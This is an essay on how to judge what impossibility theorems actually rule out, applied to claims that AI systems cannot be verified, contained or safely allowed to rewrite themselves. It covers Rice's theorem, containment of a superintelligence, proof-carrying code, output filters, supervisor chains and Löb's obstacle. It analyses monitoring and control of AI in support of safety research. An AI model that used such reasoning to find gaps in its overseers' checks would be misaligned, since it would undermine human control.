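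| Black-box simulation | Zero-knowledge protocols with a fixed number of rounds and only random messages from the verifier, if the simulator treats her program as a black box | The problem has no fast randomised algorithm | Barak's simulator, which reads the verifier's code (2001) |

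## How to tell what a negative result binds

No algorithm that sorts by comparing items two at a time can guarantee to put eight different items in order with fewer than 16 comparisons. This limit applies only to sorting by comparison, and programmers often sort long lists without comparing any two items. Someone arguing that alignment is impossible can likewise start from a correct proof and still claim more than it supports.

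### Sorting with and without comparisons

Eight items can come in 8! = 40,320 orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so 15 comparisons can produce at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different sequences of answers. At least two orders must then give the same answers, so a sorting algorithm will rearrange both lists in the same way and get at least one wrong. Sorting eight items therefore takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, and there is an algorithm that never needs more. The counting argument doesn't always give the exact minimum. For 12 items it gives 29 comparisons, but the real minimum is 30.

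Counting sort works on whole numbers from a limited range. To sort eight different numbers between 1 and 20, it sets up 20 slots, reads each number once and marks its slot. Reading off the marked slots in order gives the sorted list. For a million different numbers between 1 and 2 million, it reads a million numbers and goes through 2 million slots. Any comparison sort needs at least 18,488,885 comparisons in the worst case to sort a million different numbers.

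The theorem applies only to methods that learn about the items by comparing them, so counting sort doesn't refute it. It does apply to someone sorting eight unmarked weights with a balance scale, because she has no numbers to read, and to a panel whose members can tell which of two essays is better but can't give marks.

### Six kinds of negative result

The sorting theorem is an access-relative impossibility, one of six kinds of negative result.

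| Kind | Meaning | What would overturn it or make it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional impossibility | No method in a stated model can do the task | Only an error in the proof would overturn it; it is irrelevant if the real task lies outside the model or asks for less |
| Conditional impossibility | No efficient method can do the task if an unproved assumption holds | A disproof of the assumption |
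| Access-relative impossibility | No method limited to a stated kind of access can do the task | Richer access, such as the code as well as the outputs |
| Class-relative impossibility | No agent or protocol in a stated class can do the task | A workable design outside the class |
| Analysis-relative barrier | A certain kind of proof or analysis cannot settle the question | A proof of another kind |
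| Unsolved obstacle | The known methods fail, and nobody has proved that others must | A new method that works, or a theorem that none can |

An unsolved obstacle can end in either of two ways, as two old problems about algorithms showed in the same week of November 2026. One was the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best deterministic algorithm had come very close to linear time, but for decades nobody could close the gap. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) closed it with an algorithm whose main ideas came from an AI model.

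The other problem was how fast a computer can multiply two n by n tables of numbers, called matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen cut the exponent to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and many theorists were confident that it could fall to 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means a billion steps instead of the 100 million that an exponent of 2 would give. Until that autumn the two problems had looked much alike, since able people had tried for decades to find the algorithm they wanted for each and failed, and their failures gave little indication of which of the two algorithms existed.

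A conditional result can suddenly lose its force if its assumption is refuted. Many such results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving a certain kind of logical formula with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Any theorem of the form "if the hypothesis holds, this task is hard" remains true, but it no longer gives a reason to think the task is hard. The task may still be hard, but showing that would require a different proof.

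The refutation changed almost nothing in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better version of the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The refutation also did not show that P equals NP, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) pointed out. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power of the square root of n steps would also refute the hypothesis, but it would need 2 to the power of 100 steps for 10,000 variables. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ fell only slightly, from 97% to 95%.

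An assumption can also later be proved. Theorists had shown that if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, then for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find even an approximate answer slightly better than a standard method gives. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. Those hardness results no longer depend on the conjecture being assumed, but they still rule out fast algorithms only if P and NP differ.

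A result can be both conditional and access-relative. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis studied yes-or-no problems in which a computer learns about the input only through queries. They showed that if a conjecture about polynomials is true, a quantum computer needs at most polynomially fewer queries than an ordinary one on most inputs. An AI system has since proved the conjecture, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The result is now unconditional, but it still concerns only queries, and he stresses that it doesn't end quantum computers' advantage in general.

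A class-relative result applies only to methods that work in a certain way or to agents of a certain kind. In 1975 Robert Tarjan proved that spanning-tree algorithms following a restrictive rule for choosing comparisons need more than linear time. The history table in Zadeh (2026), *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, lists algorithms from 1984 onwards that beat Tarjan's bound on sparse networks. These algorithms don't follow the rule, so they don't contradict his proof.

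In a better-known case from voting theory, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a short list of fairness conditions. Theorists responded by looking for conditions to give up. For instance, if voters score each option out of ten, the rule can use more information than rankings, and Arrow's proof no longer applies. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), a paper about impossibility theorems in science, recommends treating a theorem's assumptions as adjustable. It contrasts Arrow's theorem with Bell's theorem in quantum physics, whose assumptions physicists usually regard as fixed, and warns that treating assumptions as fixed does harm when an assumption merely reflects a choice of model.

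In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley makes such an adjustment for AI. He starts from ethicists' theorems about conflicting objectives that can't be reduced to one another, and concludes that an AI system making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function, which gives every outcome a single score. He suggests uncertain objectives instead, such as preferences that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. But the same theorems then set a minimum on how uncertain the objectives must be.

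A barrier theorem stays true after someone gets past it, and Razborov and Rudich's theorem on natural proofs is a recent example. Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP differ is an algebraic version of the claim that P and NP differ, and theorists had seen it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers computed from a square table. The determinant is easy to compute, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits built from additions and multiplications. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. Aaronson credits diagonalization, which both proofs use in their final step, with getting them past the natural proofs barrier.

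### Questions to put to a paper

A reader can usually work out which kind of result a paper contains, and how much it matters, by asking seven questions:

1. What does the theorem quantify over, and in what order?
2. What may the method see?
3. What resources does it have?
4. Which unproved assumptions does the proof use?
5. Does the conclusion deny that a method exists, or that a proof of a certain kind exists?
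6. Is there a setting where every step of the proof holds and the broader conclusion is false?
7. Would something weaker than what the theorem forbids be enough in practice?

The scope of a negative result depends on the order of its quantifiers, which is easy to overlook. Every comparison sort needs at least 16 comparisons for some order of eight items, but no single order needs that many with every sort. For any order, there is an algorithm that checks for it first and confirms it with seven comparisons, one for each neighbouring pair. Similarly, a theorem that every safety verifier misjudges some system leaves open whether there is one system that every verifier misjudges.

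Some theorems do have the stronger order. Zadeh proves that there are networks on which every deterministic spanning-tree algorithm needs more than 1.641 comparisons per link in the worst case. The bound holds even for an algorithm designed for one of those networks after unlimited study of its layout, with only the link costs unknown at the start.

The proof of a negative result is a better guide than the definitions to how much access the verifier has to the AI system. Agarwal, for example, defines a verifier as receiving the system itself, but the proof about a simple threshold classifier lets the verifier check outputs on only finitely many inputs. The proof therefore does not cover a verifier that can read the threshold, since it would not need to query the classifier.

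Resources include time, memory, communication and random choices, and a theorem may limit some of them but not others. Zadeh counts only comparisons and allows unlimited other computation, so a faster computer doesn't help against that bound. NP-hardness concerns time, and an exponential-time algorithm can solve any problem in NP. Randomness can also matter a great deal. For spanning trees, a randomised algorithm with linear expected time appeared in 1995, 31 years before the deterministic one.

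Unproved assumptions often appear in a short phrase such as "unless P = NP", and they can apply to some parts of a theorem and not others. Agarwal's theorem on the computational difficulty of checking AI systems assumes that P and NP differ for ordinary feedforward networks, but not for systems that can run any program. Someone who quotes the theorem as a whole could easily take both parts to be unconditional.

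Asking what would contradict a conclusion helps show whether it concerns methods or proofs. A fast algorithm for satisfying formulas would show that P equals NP without contradicting Baker, Gill and Solovay, who ruled out only relativizing proofs. A sorting algorithm that never needed more than 15 comparisons for eight items would contradict the sorting theorem.

The most powerful of these tests is to look for a setting where the proof holds but the broader conclusion fails, because it doesn't require finding a mistake. Suppose someone cites the counting argument to show that no computer can sort a million different numbers in fewer than 18 million steps. If the numbers are whole numbers from 1 to 2,000,000, there are still a million factorial possible orders and each comparison still has two outcomes, so every step of the proof is correct. But counting sort finishes in about 3 million steps.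 The broader claim therefore also needs the premise that comparisons are the only way to learn about the numbers.

The answer to the last question depends on which weaker goal someone would accept. Finding only the largest of eight items takes seven comparisons, so the sorting theorem hardly matters to someone who needs just that. Settling for good average performance barely helps, because sorting eight items takes at least 15.3 comparisons on average over all orders. For spanning trees, practitioners already had nearly everything they needed before 2026, because the old algorithm exceeded linear time by a factor of at most about 4 for any network a computer could store.

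### Mechanism and reach

In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2022), Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems that apply to AI into five categories: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. These categories describe the mechanism that makes something impossible, but two results with the same mechanism can bind very different sets of methods.

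An indistinguishability argument shows that a method can't tell apart two situations that need different answers. The sorting theorem rests on one and binds only comparison sorts. The planted-string argument is another, but it also forms half of a barrier for proofs about P and NP.

The term "intractable" also covers both unconditional and conditional results. Deciding whether a player can force a win at chess, generalised to boards of any size, is EXP-complete, so the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. An NP-hardness result alone rules out such an algorithm only if P ≠ NP.

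Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge part of this difficulty. They found some of the theorems too specific, or dependent on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. They offer the results to researchers in AI safety and governance as guidelines, reminders and warnings. They conclude that the deductive theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security. Engineers in other fields work without such guarantees, and proving that certainty is impossible doesn't establish how close to it they can get.

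## Undecidability and the universal safety verifier

Many claims that nobody can verify AI systems start from Rice's theorem, an unconditional impossibility result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, that is, which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

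### A proof with a drug pump

Suppose a program reads a patient's weight and outputs a dose for a drug pump. Call the program safe if it never outputs more than 50 milligrams. A program that always outputs 500 milligrams is unsafe, while one that runs forever without output is safe by this definition, though useless.

The proof is a reduction like the one with the file-deleting agent. To find out whether a program Q halts on an input w, one could write a new program that runs Q on w, ignores the result, and then outputs 500. Writing this program doesn't require running Q, so it can be done even if Q runs forever. If Q halts on w, the new program outputs 500 for every patient and is unsafe; otherwise it never reaches its last line and is safe. A verifier that correctly labelled every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

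The same proof works for any other property that some programs have and others lack. If a program that runs forever on every input has the property, as here, one places a program without the property after Q. If it lacks the property, as with "outputs a dose for every weight", one places a program with the property after Q. In either case, the verdict shows whether Q halts.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a second argument. It uses the same self-reference as the proof that P and EXP differ. Anyone with the verifier's code can write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, then outputs 500 if the verdict is "safe" and 5 if it is "unsafe".

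No single program makes every verifier fail, because a verifier's owner can always add a line that gives the right answer for that program. The amended verifier will then fail on a different program. A sound verifier never certifies a dangerous program, so it never calls the program constructed to make it fail safe. That program then never outputs 500, so it is safe, and the verifier's error is failing to certify it.

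### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021). They define a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. They argue that such a strategy must first decide whether running R on D will do harm. As in the pump example, they construct a program that runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and afterwards harms people. This program does harm only if T halts, so an algorithm that could decide harm for every program and input would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

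To get from all programs to a superintelligence, they assume that R can simulate any other program, that D can include any program's input, and that R's language contains the harmful operation. Under these assumptions, fixing R in advance may not help, because D can describe infinitely many other programs for R to run. But the argument also requires R to do harm when such a program instructs it to, and a system that can run any program need not do that. For example, an interpreter could run whatever program it receives but only be able to print numbers on a screen. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether this interpreter will ever print 7, but it will never delete a file, because it has no instruction for doing so.

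Gumbau Mezquita overlooks this when he infers from Rice's theorem that every non-trivial alignment property of an AI system able to run any program is undecidable. The theorem concerns the set of all programs, and some questions about a single program, even a very general one, have easy answers.

Alfonseca and colleagues also require more prediction than their own example needs. A monitor could let T run indefinitely and block the harmful operation if the program ever calls it. This would prevent all the harm without blocking any harmless computation or predicting whether T halts. Großmann cites the theorem as a limit on monitoring systems while they run. The theorem does limit such monitoring if an innocent-looking action sets off a process that nobody can stop later, because the monitor then has to predict where the process will lead.

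Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction can be with "busy beavers", the tiny programs that write the most symbols before halting among all programs of their size. No algorithm can identify them in general. When the paper appeared, about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved, and they argued that a superintelligence would surely be harder to inspect. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state program with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the champion from 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, is the true winner. The general problem remains undecidable. The decades of work on such tiny programs show how hard an individual case can be, but those researchers had to deal with every program of a given size, while a developer can choose one that is easy to analyse.

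Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and trust them for practical purposes. They doubt that the same trust would be justified for a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle this.

### Safe programs without a proof

A developer could give up on deciding every case and instead look for a proof of safety within a fixed formal system. Gumbau Mezquita uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 against this approach. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can list. Every such system has statements it can neither prove nor refute. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that some safe AI systems could not be proved safe within the formal system.

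Suppose a pump program searches through all the proofs in a formal system F for a proof that the program itself never outputs more than 50 milligrams. If it finds one, it outputs 500. If F contained such a proof, the program would find it and output 500. F could then also prove that the program outputs 500, because a proof can list the program's steps, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, the program searches forever and is safe, but F can't prove that it is safe.

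The previous paragraph nevertheless proves that the program is safe by also assuming that F is consistent, which Gödel showed F can't prove. Adding this assumption to F gives a stronger system that can certify this program but not some other safe ones. Incompleteness therefore leaves some safe programs uncertified, but any certificate from a sound system is still correct. A developer whose safe program can't be certified can write a different one.

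In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a broader conclusion from the same theorems. They argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But unpredictable behaviour can stay within provable limits. Melo and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. If the last step replaces any number below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1, the output always lies between 0 and 1, even if nobody can predict its exact value.

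### Software that comes with a proof

People have proved safety properties of substantial programs. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices. Its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code always follow a formal specification, and a computer checked the proof. The kernel therefore never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, provided the proof's assumptions hold. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the developers had to prove only one program correct and could write it with the proof in mind.

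Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification as available only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and would take the state of the world as its input. But the seL4 kernel is written in C, a general-purpose language, and has to cope with whatever programs its users run. Its proof covers the kernel's own behaviour without predicting what each of those programs will do. The state of the world is harder to handle, because a proof about the world needs a model of it.

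Proofs like this used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. They show that each program, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test one by one.

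A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the specifications came from existing tests. It also says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

No person could read 180 million lines of proof, but a program can check them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI model that writes the proofs makes things up. A gatekeeper could therefore refuse to run any program that arrives without a valid proof of safety. Such a gatekeeper is a sound verifier, and it is fast if it limits the length of the proofs it accepts. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that it would prevent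 an AI system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long. That is a real drawback, but it leaves many useful programs available, as the 123 libraries show.

### What the proofs leave out

Every such proof depends on a model of the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as described. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The developers point out that a cosmic ray could change a computer's memory and that no proof gives absolute guarantees about the physical world.

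Bugs do occur in these gaps. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes results from testing a program that had been verified with the proof checker Lean. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors, but the testing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

A proof is also only as useful as its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, say in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specification and modelling. "At most one traffic light is green" is easy to state formally, but Wayne (2026) warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that some properties cannot be expressed in TLA+, a widely used specification language. The properties in Anthropic's project are mostly about programs not crashing, and a compression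 library with such a proof will work as reliably on stolen documents as on any other files.

No one has written a formal specification of acting as people want. Großmann gives an example that suggests why this may be hard. An AI system helps a drug company improve how a medicine binds to a protein, which seems harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, so the same capability could help someone do harm. Whether the system should have helped depends on facts that nobody could have written into the specification at the time. Rice's theorem does not bear on this problem, because it applies to properties that are already defined. Specifying human values remains an unsolved problem, and it matters more for AI alignment than the theorem does.

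### Machines that halt

Melo and colleagues set the specification problem aside by assuming a "judge", a program that reads an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. They accept Rice's theorem but stress that it applies to arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems only from components already proved acceptable, joined in ways that keep the whole system acceptable. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems that are guaranteed to be acceptable.

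Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of steps. If its inputs are L bits long, a computer can try all 2^L inputs and run the judge on each output. That is about a billion inputs for 30 bits, but for 300 bits there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. An AI agent is harder, because it may keep calling a language model forever. They suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty that grows with time and eventually outweighs any reward. The counter is safer, because the penalty works only if the agent actually pursues the objective it was given.

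A guarantee that a program halts doesn't by itself make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues claim that it does. For example, a program could read a whole number n, run Q for n steps, and output 500 if Q has halted by then and 5 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it is safe if and only if Q never halts, so deciding whether such programs are safe is as hard as the halting problem. The exhaustive check works only because the inputs also have a fixed length.

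Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that answering it doesn't make a system aligned. They suggest 2^80 steps as a tractable limit for such a system, but a computer doing a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to finish.

Their most useful idea is to filter the system's outputs instead of verifying the original system. A judge checks each output before it leaves the system and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default answer, so the combined system never gives an answer the judge rejects. If the original system never did either, the two systems behave identically. A verifier that can't certify the original can therefore certify an equivalent system, so the gaps that Rice and Gödel found in verification may matter very little to a developer. If the requirement is only to avoid bad outputs, the original system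 doesn't have to halt, because running forever without answering also meets it.

The safety of the outputs then depends on the judge. Some AI companies already use filters of this kind, trained on examples. Such a filter guarantees only that the outputs satisfy the trained judge, which can be wrong about what is harmful.

### Every finite configuration

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting a system to a finite machine helps with only one machine at a time. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and the links between them. A first-order sentence is a claim about those objects, for instance that every computer has a link to another one. Gumbau Mezquita treats each structure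 as a possible hardware configuration and each sentence as a safety claim.

The proof again starts from the halting problem. A table can record a program's run, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. A first-order sentence can describe a table in which the first row is the program's starting state, each later row follows from the one before by the program's rules, and some row shows the program halting. A finite table can fit this description if and only if the program halts. The negation of this sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs forever.

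It follows that no computer can even list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure. Surprisingly, considering only finite structures makes the listing harder. Every sentence that is true in all structures, finite and infinite, has a proof, so a computer can list those sentences.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can check any single fixed structure by exhaustive search, but adds that this is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. A machine with only 100 bits of memory illustrates the difficulty. A checker can follow its run while storing little more than the machine's current state and a step counter, but the run may pass through up to 2^100 states.

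This part of his argument is a conditional impossibility, because it assumes that P and PSPACE differ. He says that under this assumption some specifications have no checking procedure faster than exponential time, but the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Procedures slower than polynomial time but faster than exponential time could still exist. He also notes that not every specification is hard to check.

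If P and PSPACE differ, his conclusion that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast holds for verifiers that must handle every case. Developers usually give up completeness, like the gatekeeper who demands proofs.

His argument about finite machines also leaves out an important case, since people often prove one particular sentence for all finite structures at once. He writes that a verifier can either certify one finite structure, which gives no information about the others, or certify all of them, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out. But the theorem rules out only an algorithm that settles every sentence. For example, a short proof by induction shows that if finitely many objects stand in a strict order, one of them comes last, though the whole numbers have no last member. Similarly, a developer might prove that one design has one safety property whatever the size of its memory.

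Most developers don't need even that much. The seL4 developers prove their kernel correct for particular types of processor, and Anthropic's proofs cover one modelled processor and inputs up to a fixed size. A company that wants to use new hardware can extend the proof before it switches. The universal guarantee would matter to an inspector who had promised a correct verdict on every submitted system. Such an inspector could instead require a proof with each submission, though this would exclude some safe systems.

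Gumbau Mezquita instead wants the guarantee because an AI system that can modify itself might move into a configuration nobody has checked. If the system had to wait for a new proof before each change, its developers would need to certify only the next configuration, not every possible one.

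## Certifying a system that rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from a separate theorem that no algorithm can determine in advance whether a system that is safe today will remain safe after it changes its own code. This theorem does not apply to an agent that accepts only changes with a proof of safety, but such an agent faces the Löbian obstacle, which comes from a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

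### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable rule that takes any program and returns its replacement. If two programs compute the same thing, their replacements must also compute the same thing as each other. He counts a program that runs forever on every input as unsafe, so his theorem applies to requirements such as "the pump program outputs a dose for every weight". A rule is disruptive if it replaces at least one safe program with an unsafe one and doesn't replace the program that runs forever with a safe one.

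Under a disruptive rule, some programs keep their status as safe or unsafe, such as the program that runs forever, and others don't, such as the safe program that the rule spoils. Whether a program keeps its status depends only on what it computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide this for every program.

To show that disruptive rules exist, Gumbau Mezquita gives one under which the new program copies the old one's answer for input 0 and runs forever on every other input. Under this rule a safe program always becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict the outcome. The only hard part is finding out whether the current program is safe. This example contradicts his corollary that no algorithm can predict the outcome even when given the fact that the current program is safe.

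The corollary does hold for some other rules. Suppose the new program ignores its input, searches the old program's outputs for a 0, and outputs 0 once it finds one. The old program might read a number n, run some program Q for n steps, and output 0 if Q has halted by then and 1 otherwise. This old program halts on every input, so it is safe, but its replacement halts only if Q does, and no algorithm can decide for every Q whether Q halts.

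Gumbau Mezquita goes further and wrongly infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. A disruptive rule may spoil only programs that a developer never uses. A pump program could revise its dosing formula every night and still, as its last step, reduce any dose above 50 milligrams to 50. If the nightly revisions can't change that step, a short proof of the dose limit covers every future version.

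### An agent that waits for a proof

Suppose an agent changes its code only when it has a proof, in a sound formal system, that the new version is safe. If the current version is safe, the next one is either the same program or one proven safe. The agent never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so its rule isn't disruptive and the theorem doesn't apply.

Gumbau Mezquita considers an arrangement like this, in which the system halts after each change until a verifier has checked it. He objects that the new check has no general guarantee of correctness. But if the proof system is sound, every approval is correct, and the only missing guarantee is that a proof will be found. He also writes that nobody can renew the certificate before the change happens, but the agent can do so by writing the new version and proving it safe before running it. He accepts that his theorem no longer applies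 if developers limit the system to a small, fixed set of harmless changes.

An agent that waits for proofs misses some good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates that approve or reject updates. The self-reference argument that rules out a universal safety verifier also applies to these gates, so every gate that always reaches a verdict must approve some bad update or reject some good one. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, because a computer could simulate every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict.

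A gate that requires proof that an update is an improvement can err only by rejecting real improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, designed in 2003, has such a gate and rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. Moser and colleagues show that this kind of gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer can list all the updates that have proofs but not all the real improvements, since some are improvements only because the old program would have run forever.

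The proofs must also concern the right property. In another example from the same paper, a program can solves all 10 tasks in a test, but too slowly to score any points under the time limit. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate that checks the score perfectly would approve every update. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

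### Chains of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that developers can't solve the problem by having one AI system supervise another. He holds that a supervisor able to audit a general AI system must be general too, and he assumes that the supervisor rewrites itself by a disruptive rule. His theorem then applies to the supervisor, so no algorithm can certify that it will go on supervising correctly. A second supervisor above the first has the same problem. A chain of any finite length ends with a supervisor that nobody has certified, and an infinite chain has no certified member. He directs this argument at scalable oversight, including debate.

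A small, verified proof checker doesn't fit his assumptions because it doesn't need to be general or to rewrite itself, so the chain can stop there.

He requires an equally general supervisor because a weaker one can examine the system's behaviour on only some inputs, and a change might affect only the others. This argument is sound for supervisors that see only behaviour, so the impossibility it establishes is access-relative. A supervisor that reads code or proofs can establish a fact about all inputs at once. The regress remains a serious worry for supervisors that keep learning while they supervise and give verdicts without proofs.

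### Löb's theorem

An agent that waits for proofs has to show that its new version is safe, including whatever that version later decides to do. If the new version also does only what it can prove safe, its actions will be safe as long as whatever it can prove is true, but Löb's theorem blocks the original agent from proving that this condition holds.

Let S be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Write □A for the statement "A has a proof in S". Löb's theorem is:

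If S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

S can prove "if S can prove A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. If A is the false statement 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's result that a consistent S can't prove its own consistency.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L equivalent to "if S proves L, then A", or □L → A. Suppose S proves □A → A.

1. If L has a proof, then S can check that proof and so prove that L has one. S therefore proves □L → □□L.
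2. A proof of L gives a proof of □L → A. Combined with a proof of □L, which step 1 supplies, it gives a proof of A. So S proves □L → □A.
3. Since S also proves □A → A, it proves □L → A.
4. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L. It can check this proof, so it also proves □L.
5. From steps 3 and 4, S proves A.

These steps rely on a few simple rules about provability, and many theories of knowledge and belief have similar ones. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

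### Why the agent cannot approve its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied the theorem to agents that build others like themselves. Suppose an agent controls the drug pump and gives a dose only when it has a proof in S that the dose is safe. It is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same S, and it can read all of the successor's code.

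1. Before handing over, the agent needs a proof in S that every dose the successor gives will be safe.
2. From the code, it can prove that the successor gives a dose only after finding a proof in S that the dose is safe.
3. So if the successor gives a dose d, the agent can conclude □(d is safe).
4. To conclude that d really is safe, it needs □(d is safe) → (d is safe).
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for doses that S can already prove safe.

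For example, S proves that a dose of 500 milligrams is unsafe, so the agent has to rule out that the successor will ever find a proof that it is safe. Such a proof would make S inconsistent, so the agent needs to know that S is consistent, which S can't prove.

The agent could avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's proofs as it arrives. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) points out that this is strange, because even if the successor only proves theorems for the agent, the agent can't act on learning that a theorem has been proved. It must check the whole proof line by line, though it knows the proof will pass. Checking every proof also loses much of the benefit of having a faster successor. Listing the successor's actions beforehand isn't practical either, because a more capable reasoner will probably think of actions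 that the agent can't foresee. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares that addresses this part of the problem under the name "Vingean reflection".

The difficulty arises only because the successor's safety depends on its proofs. If the successor just compared every dose with 50 and cut the larger ones, the agent could prove it safe directly from its code. That works when a short calculation can show whether an action is safe, but many decisions need longer reasoning.

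The obstacle also doesn't apply to the agent's developers. Anyone who believes S is sound can conclude that every agent in the chain is safe, however long the chain. The developers could therefore put a fixed proof checker between the agent and the pump and let the agent rewrite only the part that searches for proofs. A bad rewrite might waste time, but it couldn't get an unsafe dose past the checker. Weaver mentions a restriction of this kind. The drawback is that the agent can never improve its own standards of proof.

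### Weaker successors and unspecified numbers

One way round the obstacle is to give each agent a stronger formal system than its successor. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system (S₁, S₂ and so on) be the previous one plus the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈. After ten handovers the chain reaches S₀ and has to stop. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each generation can prove fewer statements than the one before, even though the system is meant to improve itself.

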